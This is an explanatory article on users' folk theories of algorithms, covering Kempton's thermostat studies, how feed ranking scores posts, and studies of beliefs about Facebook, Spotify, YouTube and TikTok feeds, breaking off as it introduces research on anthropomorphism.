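# Ordinary users' folk theories of what algorithms intend, and what those theories predict

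## What is a folk theory of an algorithm?

People who use social media feeds, video recommendations and chatbots seldom know how the software works, and the companies that run it disclose only parts of it. Users come up with their own informal explanations to make sense of what a system does and to decide how to act. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, call these explanations folk theories. For example, someone who believes that Facebook buries any post without early likes will think hard about when to post.

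The term "folk theory" came to HCI from anthropology and cognitive science, where researchers had studied everyday beliefs about things like how objects move and how household machines work. People's beliefs about one of those machines, the thermostat, clearly show what a folk theory is and what it can predict.

### The thermostat

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about how they heat their homes and found two explanations of how a thermostat works. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it at the chosen setting. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water. If the house is at 55°F and the owner wants it at 68°F, the feedback theory leads them to turn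 the dial to 68 and wait, while the valve theory leads them to turn it to 80 to heat the house faster, then turn it back down once the room feels warm.

The valve theory is false. Most home furnaces run at a single rate, so the house warms to 68 at the same speed whether the dial is set to 68 or 80. The higher setting only keeps the furnace running past 68.

Yet the false theory predicts its holder's behavior well. A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's accelerator: the higher you turn it, the more heat comes out. When Kempton asked what he might do in a cold house, Bill said he might turn the dial up high, then down again shortly afterward. He also thought the user had to keep the temperature steady by matching the heat coming in with the heat leaking out, a belief that gives people a reason to keep adjusting the dial.

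Kempton looked for this pattern in automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, and picked out two houses. In one, the setting changed at about eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, when people came and went. In the other, someone moved the dial almost every waking hour, and over two years the settings ranged from 61 to 85°F. The second record is what one would expect from a household with the valve theory. But Kempton could not interview either household, and conceded that a family quarrelling over the temperature might produce the same record.

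Kempton's follow-up study, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, drew on seven Michigan houses where instruments recorded the thermostat settings and interviewers talked to the residents. In one house, a grandmother named Jonelle and her family moved the dial between 50 and 86°F within a week. Jonelle explained that she turned it to 85 to get the house hot, not to reach exactly 85, and would then turn it back down. A couple in their early sixties, who understood the thermostat as a switch, followed a daily schedule of about 62°F at night and about 70°F when at home. The residents' theories matched the records in both houses, though Kempton added that two examples "cannot provide any proof of a causal link".

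### What counts as a folk theory

Kempton calls these theories "folk" because a social group shares them and because people acquire them from everyday experience or from each other. They are "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. The valve idea meets both criteria, since people learn it from taps, gas burners and accelerators and then apply it to the thermostat. Kempton contrasts folk theories with institutionalized theories, which specialists acquire from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

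A folk theory need not be wrong. The feedback theory is one, and heating engineers consider it simplified but essentially correct. A misconception, by contrast, is a belief that is mistaken by the standard of the expert account. A folk theory may contain several misconceptions or none, and a person may hold a misconception without much of a theory around it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give a current example involving an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little supervision. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control software should leave out. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may end up sending passwords or private data to an outside company. This misconception concerns a single feature, and it can do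 harm even if the user has no wider theory of what the agent is or wants.

Researchers dispute whether people's beliefs are consistent enough to be called a "theory". The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued in the 1980s that what look like coherent naive theories of physics are loose collections of fragments, which people apply as the situation prompts them. Kempton's interviews suggested that people's beliefs are more connected than that, but Kempton allowed that "theory" might imply more consistency than people really have. Jonelle's account supports the sceptics. She described the furnace switching itself on when the house cooled, which fits the feedback theory, but she also spoke of a "high heat" that came out at higher settings, which does not. Research on feeds also tends to support the sceptics. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and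 colleagues drew on earlier experiments in which people's folk theories were often fragmentary and existed side by side. They also stress that people care more about whether a theory is useful than whether it is correct, so a theory is "good enough" if it helps them reach a goal.

HCI researchers have not settled on one definition of a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) identifies four in use. All four describe informal knowledge, but one requires an intuitive causal explanation, while another requires only a way of understanding the world that did not come directly from formal instruction in science. A vague sense that "the algorithm" is a mysterious outside influence meets the looser definition but hardly meets the stricter one, because it doesn't explain what causes what.

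A related term is "mental model", a person's inner picture of a system's parts and workings, used to guess what the system will do next. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues describe a mental model as a functional blueprint, and a folk theory as a less formal, less mechanical and broader set of guiding beliefs about the whole system. Bill's picture of a lever that sets the rate of a heat generator is a mental model. His folk theory includes that picture and his view that keeping the temperature steady is up to him. In practice, the distinction is blurry. Kempton called the valve idea a folk theory in one paper and a folk model in the next, and Sanchez, Yun and colleagues complain that researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

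In *The algorithmic imaginary*, the media scholar Taina Bucher (2016) proposed the title phrase as a third term for how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function, along with what these ideas make possible. Bucher insists that it is not a false belief, and that it includes more than mental models because it takes in mood and feeling. One interviewee, a New York student, saw dating apps and pregnancy apps in the same set of Facebook suggestions and joked that Facebook seemed to think she was pregnant, single, broke and overweight. She had a fair idea of why this happened, but Bucher was interested in how it felt to have software classify her that way. Schellewald, Firth and Lin (2026), in *Algorithmic imaginaries*, use this attention to emotion to distinguish the concept from mental models and folk theories.

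Bucher also claims that users' beliefs about an algorithm can help shape it. Another interviewee, Lucas, deliberately liked and commented on friends' posts because he believed that this would push the posts into more people's feeds. Software that learns from likes and comments then has different data to learn from. People's beliefs about a furnace don't change how it works in this way. Schulz (2023), in *A new algorithmic imaginary*, objects that Bucher starts only from the user's side, when designers also imagine their users and machine learning forecasts what those users will do.

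### How researchers find out what people believe

Researchers cannot observe a folk theory directly, so they infer it from what people say, choose or do, and each method leaves something out.

Interviews give the fullest picture. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues spent 60 to 90 minutes interviewing each of 28 people who posted on Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. They asked about posts that had done unexpectedly badly, because an expectation violation, in which a system does something the user's theory rules out, helps reveal the theory. The sample was narrow, since everyone was aged 19 to 25 and recruited around one university in the American Midwest. A deeper weakness of interviews is that people try to be helpful, which can make their answers misleading. In her first interview, Jonelle gave Kempton the impression that she kept a regular daily heating schedule, and he believed it until the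 recordings showed otherwise. Interviews can also lead people to form theories they didn't have before. While answering questions, Bill worked out that his parents' furnace must switch itself on and off according to the temperature. Seven months later he told Kempton, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me". By then he had forgotten the theory and had probably gone back to his old way of using the dial.

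Probes are tasks that make people show their reasoning, such as drawing the system, thinking aloud or predicting what it will do next. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues wrote each factor a participant had mentioned on an index card and asked the participant to arrange the cards in a flowchart of how the platform would use them. They then added cards with factors from earlier studies and asked the participant to revise the flowchart. This kind of task draws out detail that conversation may miss. But a flowchart made on request is probably tidier than the thinking behind it, and the extra cards may plant ideas. The interviewers tried to limit these effects by telling participants that there were no wrong answers and that they had no accurate model to compare the answers with.

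Surveys can show how common a theory is, which a few dozen interviews cannot. But they measure only the theories that researchers thought to ask about, and small changes in the survey can change the answers. Kempton reports an unpublished survey that asked 43 college students how they would heat a cold house as quickly as possible. The share who would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which questions about similar devices came first. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm the house faster. From these figures and his own interviews, Kempton guessed that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory, and the evidence does not support a much narrower estimate. In a vignette experiment, a method related to the survey, people judge a short written story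 whose details vary between groups. This isolates the effect of one detail, but people are judging a story instead of a system they actually use.

In text analysis, researchers collect what people have already written. Bucher searched Twitter over nine months for mentions of the Facebook algorithm, some alongside words like "weird", "creepy" and "great", then wrote to 47 of the people who had posted and got email replies from 25. The tweets record people's reactions when something surprised them, before any researcher had asked a question, but they leave out people who noticed nothing or who noticed something and did not tweet.

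Records of behaviour do not depend on what people choose to say, but they do not show people's reasons. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) analysed a year of radiator settings from 47 care-home flats in the south of England. In 49% of households, residents adjusted the heating as the weather changed, which the paper compared to the behaviour of people with a feedback model. Another 26.5% followed some strategy of their own, and 24.5% barely touched the controls. The record of a resident who never touches the dial would look the same whether they held the feedback theory, the valve theory or none.

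These differences make it hard to compare studies. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that drew out people's mental models of AI systems, and found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is. Feeds are also harder to inspect than the thermostats Kempton studied, which he could open to look at the switch. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues point out that academics usually study platforms with "the black box fully intact", so they may know what users believe without being able to tell how accurate those beliefs are.

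### How a feed ranks posts

The box is not wholly closed, however, and the basic arithmetic is simple. A feed is a list of posts or videos that software chooses and orders for each user. To order them, the software needs a ranking objective, the quantity it is built to maximise, such as predicted likes, replies or watch time. In many feeds this is a weighted sum. For each post, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

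score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Take an invented feed with two actions, where a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34 |

Post B ranks first because of the weights, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If a reply counted for 3, both posts would score 0.13, and if it counted for less, post A would rank first.

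Suppose post B is a provocative remark about parking. A user who sees remarks like it at the top every day, each with an argument under it, may well conclude that the feed wants quarrels. Nothing in the formula refers to quarrels, and it would rank a friendly question about soup just as high if the question were as likely to draw a reply. But the user sees only the posts and their order, not the weights or probabilities.

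Real feeds work on the same principle with more terms. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes a model that predicts the probabilities of various kinds of engagement and a final score that combines them by weight. The weights can be very unequal, as an earlier release showed. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports figures that a former Facebook data scientist found in a file published in 2023. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered 75. A reply therefore counted for as much as 54 likes, compared with 10 in the invented example. With a weight of 54, post B would score 1.66 and post A 0.64. That release lacked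 key parameters and the data, so outsiders could read how the scoring worked but could not reproduce the feed.

### What "intend" can mean

When a user says that the feed wants quarrels, or that it is trying to do something, the claim could be about the company's purpose, such as selling advertising. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson argues that social media companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design feeds. The claim could instead be about the ranking objective, the sum in the example above. This objective is a fact about the software that someone with access to the code could check, though it is not a wish. Or the claim could describe a purpose that users read into the output because what appears on the screen looks deliberate.

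A company's purpose, its algorithm's objective and the algorithm's output can differ. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules* recounts, from internal documents, how Facebook added reactions such as "Wow", "Sad" and "Angry" and scored them higher than the like in the sum that served as the algorithm's objective. The purpose was presumably to increase engagement and advertising revenue. According to Facebook's own research, the output included a lot of misinformation and clickbait, and the company then reversed course and demoted such posts. A user at the time who said "Facebook wants me angry" would have been close to right about the objective but wrong about the company's purpose, since anger was at most a means to engagement and the company dropped the policy when it saw the results.

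Users in many settings attribute intent to algorithms, meaning they say that a system, or the company behind it, acts on purpose. Maragh-Lloyd, Stoldt and colleagues (2025) studied politically active social media users through 29 interviews and a survey of 1,100 people in *They're trying to influence me to gain the more acceptable viewpoint*, a title that attributes a political aim to an unnamed "they". A creator whose audience suddenly shrinks may suspect shadowbanning, which means reducing the reach of a user's posts without telling them. Someone who sees an advertisement for a thing they have just talked about may feel that their phone was listening. Researchers call the sense of being watched or listened to perceived surveillance, whether or not it is accurate.

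People also talk this way about machines with no company agenda behind them. A Michigan farmer told Kempton that the furnace was a "she" who would "kick off automatically", and others spoke of the thermostat feeling too cold. Such talk may be just a handy way to describe a switch, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. It may also accompany mind perception, the extent to which people credit something with agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). A researcher who hears "it wants" still has to find out which the speaker means.

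### What "predict" can mean

A folk theory can forecast what a system will do, and a false one can still forecast well. The valve theory of the thermostat implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, which is true, though the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat. It implies that the dial needs turning up in cold weather, and in many houses it does, because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It also suggests turning the dial up high in a cold house, which is sound advice because walls and clothing warm more slowly than air, so a person feels chilly for a while after the air has reached 68. The feedback theory is more accurate but can lead people astray. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no saving in lowering the thermostat at night, because reheating the house would use up whatever they had saved. He understood that the thermostat is a switch but had no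 theory of heat loss. DeVito (2021) observes in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* that platforms change constantly, so a theory that forecast a feed's behaviour well last year may need revising.

A folk theory can help predict what its holder will do even if it is false. An observer who knows that Jonelle holds the valve theory can expect her to adjust the dial. The prediction fails when something else overrides the theory. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold, just as someone with the feedback theory would. The prediction also fails when the theory doesn't affect the choice. Most of Kempton's homeowners thought that closing off a room saved heat in proportion to its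 volume, but the saving depends on the room's outside walls. This mistake had no measurable effect on what they did, partly because American houses have few large rooms without outside walls.

Researchers most want to forecast people's reliance on AI systems, which means acting on what a system says or does. Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system, and people can express a lot of it while relying on the system very little. Misuse is relying on a system for a task it is not fit for, and disuse is refusing to rely on it where it would help. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) tests experimentally whether people's beliefs about what an AI system is affect how they respond to it.

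Finally, the theories that a whole population holds might forecast how the public will react to a change or a failure, even if they don't predict each person's reaction. Individual differences like Bill's scruples and Jonelle's draughty household could cancel out in a large group, leaving the average response predictable. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz studied the #RIPTwitter protest against an algorithmic change to Twitter, and linked such backlashes to inaccurate understandings of how the systems work and to mismatches between what designers and users intend. They worked from public tweets about the change, so the theories they found were expressed during the reaction. A strict forecast would require recording people's theories before the change.

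## What do people believe about the feeds they scroll?

People can form a theory of how a feed chooses posts only once they notice that it chooses them. In the early 2010s, many Facebook users did not know that the site filtered their feeds. Hamilton, Karahalios, Sandvig and Eslami (2014) reported that an informal survey of users had found almost no awareness of the filter. One professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?"

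### Users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues studied the question more carefully in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked participants whether a hypothetical friend's public story would appear in their feeds, and why they might have missed posts they wanted to see. Of the 40, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought it showed everything their friends posted, and that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

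The researchers then used FeedVis, a tool they had built, to show participants what Facebook had left out. It displayed two columns side by side, one with everything the participant's friends had posted over a week or less and the other with only the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Many participants who had not known about the filter were astonished at how much longer the first column was, and one compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix".

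FeedVis also showed 11 of them that they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. Another participant, whose words gave the study its title, had never seen a certain friend post and had concluded that the two of them weren't close. Some thought that friends had dropped them over politics. According to *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020), Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray found in 2015 that some Facebook users similarly thought posts were missing because friends had chosen who could see them. These users attributed intent to a friend because they did not know that software was choosing which posts they saw.

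The 15 participants who already knew about the filter used Facebook more actively. They opened it about 27 times a day on average, against about 7 for the rest, though a few very heavy users probably raise the higher average. All 15 posted at least occasionally and had tried changing at least one feed setting. The two groups did not differ noticeably in years on Facebook, number of friends or the share of posts that Facebook hid. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people do not learn about a filter just by looking at its output. It is unclear which came first, though, since changing the settings may teach people about the filter, and knowing about it gives them more reason to change the settings.

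Nineteen of the 40 participants were unhappy or angry about what Facebook had hidden, especially posts by family and close friends. When the researchers let participants re-sort their feeds, they moved 43% of their friends into a different category of visibility, but only 17% of the posts. By the end, 21 had come to appreciate the filter, since much of what it hid was birthday greetings and chat between other people. Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 replied. Of these, 21 said they had started trying to influence what they saw, and 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. These are self-reports, and the study had no control group to show how many would have changed their habits anyway.

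### Ten theories of one feed

As participants looked through FeedVis, they talked about why Facebook might have shown one post and hidden another, and the researchers saved these explanations for a later paper. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) reports ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users, apparently the same people. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* lists all ten with examples in users' words.

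| Theory | What the user believes |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more I interact with someone, the more of their posts I see |
| Global popularity | The more likes and comments a post gets, the more people see it |
| Control panel | My settings, and the posts I hide, determine what appears |
| Format | Text, photos and videos reach different numbers of people |
| Original content | My own photo travels further than one I reshare |
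| Narcissus | I see more from people who are like me |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly can crowd out everyone else |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some share of the posts by chance |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing, and nobody can know how it works |

Most of these folk theories name a cause and an effect, so they are theories in the strict sense. The Eye of Providence is vaguer. One man took some friends' very liberal posts in his feed as a sign that Facebook had perceived his own politics, but he didn't explain how.

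FeedVis had deliberate "seams", visible hints of what the automation was doing, such as white gaps where Facebook had left out a post. Designers often want software to be seamless, so that it hides its workings. With the seams in view, participants quickly developed theories, revised them as they went along, and made plans based on them.

When the researchers asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds, for instance to see a story by a cousin, people used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. One woman said that if Facebook told her what to do, she would do it. People probably relied on these two theories because they involve things a user can do, such as liking a post or changing a setting. Someone who believes that Facebook favours new friends, or picks posts at random, has nothing to adjust. Even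 before they saw FeedVis, a few of the participants who knew about the filter were also commenting on their own posts, because they thought comments would carry the posts into more feeds.

Even when a theory suggests an action, it may not be enough to predict what its holder will do. In the follow-up emails, some participants who had come to believe in the personal engagement theory said they now clicked "like" more selectively, because each click would affect what they saw later. Others clicked it more often, to keep a friend's posts coming. Predicting what either group would do requires knowing what they wanted from the feed as well as how they thought it worked.

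The study may have produced some of the theories it reports, as Kempton's questions about the furnace did with Bill, because a researcher was asking participants to explain an unfamiliar display as they looked at it. Seams also have limits as a means of persuasion. *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), a dissertation by the lead researcher on both Facebook papers, tested explanations of software that filters online reviews. More transparency about how the software made its decisions helped people understand them but did not change whether people agreed with them.

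### Spotify as a buddy or a machine

Theories about a feed of friends' posts concern friends, but Spotify recommends music, so its users have other things to explain. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, interviewed 30 heavy users in Costa Rica and held four focus groups with 22 more. They asked the focus groups to draw how Spotify worked, and two main theories emerged.

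In the first, Spotify is a kind of person who watches its users to find them music. People drew it with eyes, limbs and a smile, and called it a little buddy or, when it pushed too many songs, "a very annoying dude". In one focus group, a participant called it "a stalker". Another, who did not want to humanise Spotify, suggested "online hacker" instead, though a hacker is also a person. Most seemed to accept being watched in exchange for good recommendations. They were less forgiving of Spotify's motives, and one woman said it wanted to be her friend only because it was making money.

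In the second theory, Spotify is a machine that users train. People who held this theory drew it as boxes and circles, and an engineering student called it "a feedback control system". They thought the recommendations would improve if they gave it enough data by liking and skipping songs. Juliana, a doctoral student, described deleting unwanted songs and telling the service "Not this".

Both groups thought Spotify used listening habits, moods and the features of the music itself, but they disagreed about how. Those who saw it as a buddy thought it recommended what people similar to them liked on average. Those who saw it as a machine thought it calculated an increasingly exact formula for each individual. A researcher who asked only which factors mattered would have missed this difference.

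People with different theories also behaved differently. People who saw Spotify as a machine felt obliged to do their part, so they tapped the heart on songs they liked, followed artists and replayed music to establish a pattern. Those who saw it as a buddy alternated between following its recommendations and resisting them. One man could not let a week pass without playing the list Spotify had compiled for him, while others ignored recommendations or kept to their own playlists when they felt too closely watched. This evidence comes from what people said in interviews and groups, since the researchers did not look at listening records. Many people also drew on both theories, so users cannot simply be sorted into two types.

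Siles and colleagues suggest that people adopt one theory over the other because it helps them to be a certain kind of person. Several participants cited their training to justify their view. When one focus group member described Spotify as a social being, Viviana, who studied engineering, asked whether the speaker was an arts major. But some engineers personified Spotify, and some artists saw it as a system.

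*Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* reports seven theories from interviews with 19 Spotify users in the United States and Canada, grouped under agency, context, trust and feelings. The counts of two, seven and ten partly reflect how finely each team sorted its transcripts, so they don't show that North Americans have more theories than Costa Ricans. Siles and colleagues, for example, reported only the two theories that were most coherent and most typical of their data.

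### YouTube and the company behind it

Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany who watched YouTube videos but did not make them. All were well educated and none had training in computing. They knew that YouTube recommended videos automatically but had a limited understanding of how. Their explanations fell into four groups, concerning their own previous actions, social media, the recommender system itself and company policy.

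The last group differs from the beliefs collected in studies of Facebook, which were mostly about mechanisms such as likes and settings. Some of these viewers thought that the organisation's decisions shaped what they saw. Alvarado and colleagues therefore distinguish four actors that people hold responsible for a recommendation: the user, other users, the algorithm and the organisation. The distinction also helps make sense of the other studies. In the control panel theory the user is in charge, in the global popularity theory other users are, and the woman who said that Spotify befriended her for money was talking about the organisation.

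### TikTok as a strainer

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, consists largely of videos by strangers, so creators depend on the algorithm to find them an audience. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States and identified a belief they call the Identity Strainer Theory. It holds that the algorithm, like a kitchen strainer, holds back videos connected with marginalised identities, such as those based on race, body size or LGBTQ identity. People who believed this tried to resist, for instance by engaging with videos by creators they thought TikTok was suppressing.

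This theory accuses a platform of discrimination more directly than any other in this section, but fifteen interviews cannot show how common it is. In *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025) surveyed 627 users in the United Kingdom and found that marginalised users often felt censored for content that broke none of TikTok's rules, so the feeling is not limited to a few Americans. Because the survey measured users' experiences, it does not establish whether TikTok actually suppresses such videos.

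*Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) reports interviews with 10 Black femme creators who felt that TikTok pushed them into stereotyped roles, which the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins has called controlling images. In these creators' version of the strainer, it lets through some videos by Black women and holds back those that don't fit the stereotype. A creator who believed this might worry about which kinds of video TikTok would promote, as well as whether it would promote any.

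### How theories form and change

The Facebook users who already knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve of the 15 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that, with so many people posting, something must be limiting what they saw. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, and they seem to have concluded that posts from their personal profiles were filtered too.

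DeVito and colleagues sort the sources of folk theories into endogenous ones, which come from using the platform, and exogenous ones, which come from outside it, such as news articles. Most of the theories they heard from 28 young Facebook, Twitter and Instagram users combined several pieces of information. They explain how people gather this information with information foraging theory, which likens a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. The person weighs how useful a source is likely to be against the time it will take. In this case the person's goal is to make a certain impression on others, so someone who wants to look polished online might look for different information from someone who wants to look candid.

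Other technology is an important source of these theories. Juliana thought that Spotify's algorithm worked like Netflix's because both kept recommending the same sort of thing. Other Costa Rican users formed their idea of Spotify by contrasting it with Apple Music or YouTube. People can therefore carry mistakes or insights about one feed into their theory of another.

DeVito and colleagues also found that some theories were much easier to change than others. This matters for prediction because a theory recorded in one interview may change within a month. To study how people adapt, DeVito later followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks with a series of prompts and follow-up interviews. None was a professional creator, but all had strong reasons to care about who saw their posts.

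DeVito gives the example of a closeted woman who uses Facebook both for her local queer community and to stay in touch with her intolerant family. She believes Facebook shows posts to people who seem interested in the subject, so she fills her queer posts with tags and keywords her family would never follow. Her strategy works for a month, then fails when Facebook changes something.

To adapt, a user first has to notice that something has changed. Changes to a feed are often small and unannounced, and may not affect a given user directly. People also tend to treat a change in the algorithm and a decision by the company as the same thing. For DeVito, a change is anything the user perceives as one, whether or not the platform did anything, because users act on what they perceive. Someone who blames a new algorithm for an unpopular post may well post differently next time, even if the post was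 unpopular only because it was dull.

According to DeVito, how people then adapt depends on how complex their theorising is and on their overall relationship with the platform, which DeVito discusses as "perceived platform spirit". A person with only a vague awareness of an algorithm has less to revise than someone with a detailed picture. So two people could notice the same change and revise their theories differently.

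### Outside the United States

In 2026 the communication scholar Pranav Malhotra published interviews with 30 urban Indians in *New Media & Society*. Most were upper-middle-class, and 24 were in Delhi. According to the University of Michigan's *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians' beliefs about algorithms*, social status and cultural narratives about technology shape how people make sense of algorithms. The article's main title, "They have my kundli", refers to the birth chart that Indian astrologers use to read a person's character and future.

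Most of Malhotra's participants held the personal engagement theory, familiar from the Illinois study, that a platform recommends more of whatever they engage with. But awareness of algorithms was far higher than Eslami and colleagues had found a decade earlier. Malhotra kept the word "algorithm" out of the questions until the end, and most participants used it anyway. Many also thought that older or less educated people knew nothing about algorithms. Malhotra interprets this as a claim to status, in which knowing about algorithms sets a person apart from the masses.

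Participants also gave other people a larger part in their explanations. Some believed their friends' searches and likes affected their own feeds, and that a single funny video from a friend could disrupt their recommendations. Several thought private WhatsApp messages influenced what they saw on Instagram, since Meta owns both. Malhotra calls this view of personalisation relational rather than centred on the individual. Similarly, many users in Costa Rica saw Spotify as part of their friendships. But the Facebook users in Illinois also had theories about popularity, similar people and noisy friends, so the contrast with Americans may be one of emphasis.

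Siles and colleagues offer cultural explanations for what they found in Costa Rica. The country abolished its army in 1948 and has no history of mass state surveillance, so being watched by Spotify may seem less threatening there. Costa Ricans also value social harmony highly, which may be why pushy recommendations seem rude. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers interviewed people only in Costa Rica, and they call for comparative studies themselves. Without such studies, it is hard to tell whether these theories are specific to Costa Rica or whether Spotify encourages them everywhere.

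Research in China has focused on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The subtitle of *Negotiating algorithmic time* (2026) attributes a "Confucian folk theory" to older Chinese adults. The study is about how they negotiate time on the app, whereas most research has looked at the choice of content. Lin (2025), in *Oscillation Between Resist and to Not?*, examines how Douyin users waver over whether to resist the algorithm's choices, much as some Spotify users did in Costa Rica.

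### Whom the researchers asked

Nearly all of these findings come from studies of a few dozen people at most, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Eslami and colleagues used quotas to match the national mix of gender, age, race and class, which is more than most studies attempt, but just over half of their 40 participants studied or worked at the University of Illinois. Siles and colleagues recruited through a university's social media profiles and deliberately chose heavy users, who have had more opportunity to form theories. Malhotra found participants through a flyer on social media, personal contacts and referrals. The samples include very few people with little education and very few who use these services only occasionally.

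Some researchers study people for whom the feed has unusually high stakes, such as DeVito's LGBTQ+ participants. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held design workshops with 21 people diagnosed with mental illness, who had also developed cause-and-effect explanations of social media. Because such people may notice things that others miss, they are a good source of theories but a poor guide to what the average user thinks.

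The 62.5% who did not know about Facebook's filter were 25 people in Illinois, studied more than a decade ago. Some researchers doubted such figures even then. DeVito and colleagues have argued that studies underestimated awareness because they overlooked vague, abstract ideas of an algorithm. The studies of middle-aged YouTube viewers and urban Indians suggest that most educated users now know that software chooses what they see, although neither gives a reliable percentage.

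Larger studies capture less of each person's reasoning. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds in a study of 3,375 people. In two further studies, of 1,547 and 1,597 people, they used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, to group the metaphors into a few underlying theories. A metaphor can show whether someone thinks of a feed as friendly or sinister, but it is less likely to show whether they believe that commenting on a cousin's photo will bring up more of the cousin's posts, which is the kind of belief that would help predict what they do next.

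## Why do people say that an algorithm wants something?

Long before algorithmic feeds existed, people talked about machines, and even drawings, as if they had wishes. Psychologists began studying why in the 1940s, and their work helps explain why a listener might call Spotify "a very annoying dude" and how literally to take the remark.

### Triangles with motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one woman described it almost entirely as geometry, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected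 story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people. Their answers therefore show how far viewers agree about the characters, but not how readily they see the shapes as people without being told to. All but one described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Heider and Simmel traced these judgments to particular movements. The small triangle and the disc seem to be allies because they appear, move about and leave together. The large triangle seems strong mainly because it wins the fight, and its size probably matters less.

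Heider and Simmel then showed 44 other women the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, and one viewer made the film into a parable about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate. It seems that people see agents in such movements almost automatically, but the motives they supply depend on how clearly the movements suggest them.

Researchers have since found the same tendency with other shapes and other plots. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, clips of 13 to 23 seconds can tell stories that have nothing to do with fighting. This research used animated shapes, so applying it to feeds takes a further step. But Heider and Simmel argued that viewers make sense of a string of events by treating persons as the causes, and a feed also produces a string of events. For example, someone lingers on a video about a break-up, and three more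 follow. The viewer sees the sequence but not the scores that produced it, and a motive is an easy way to connect the events.

### When people humanise things

Anthropomorphising means crediting something nonhuman with humanlike characteristics, motives or emotions. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three conditions under which people are likely to do it.

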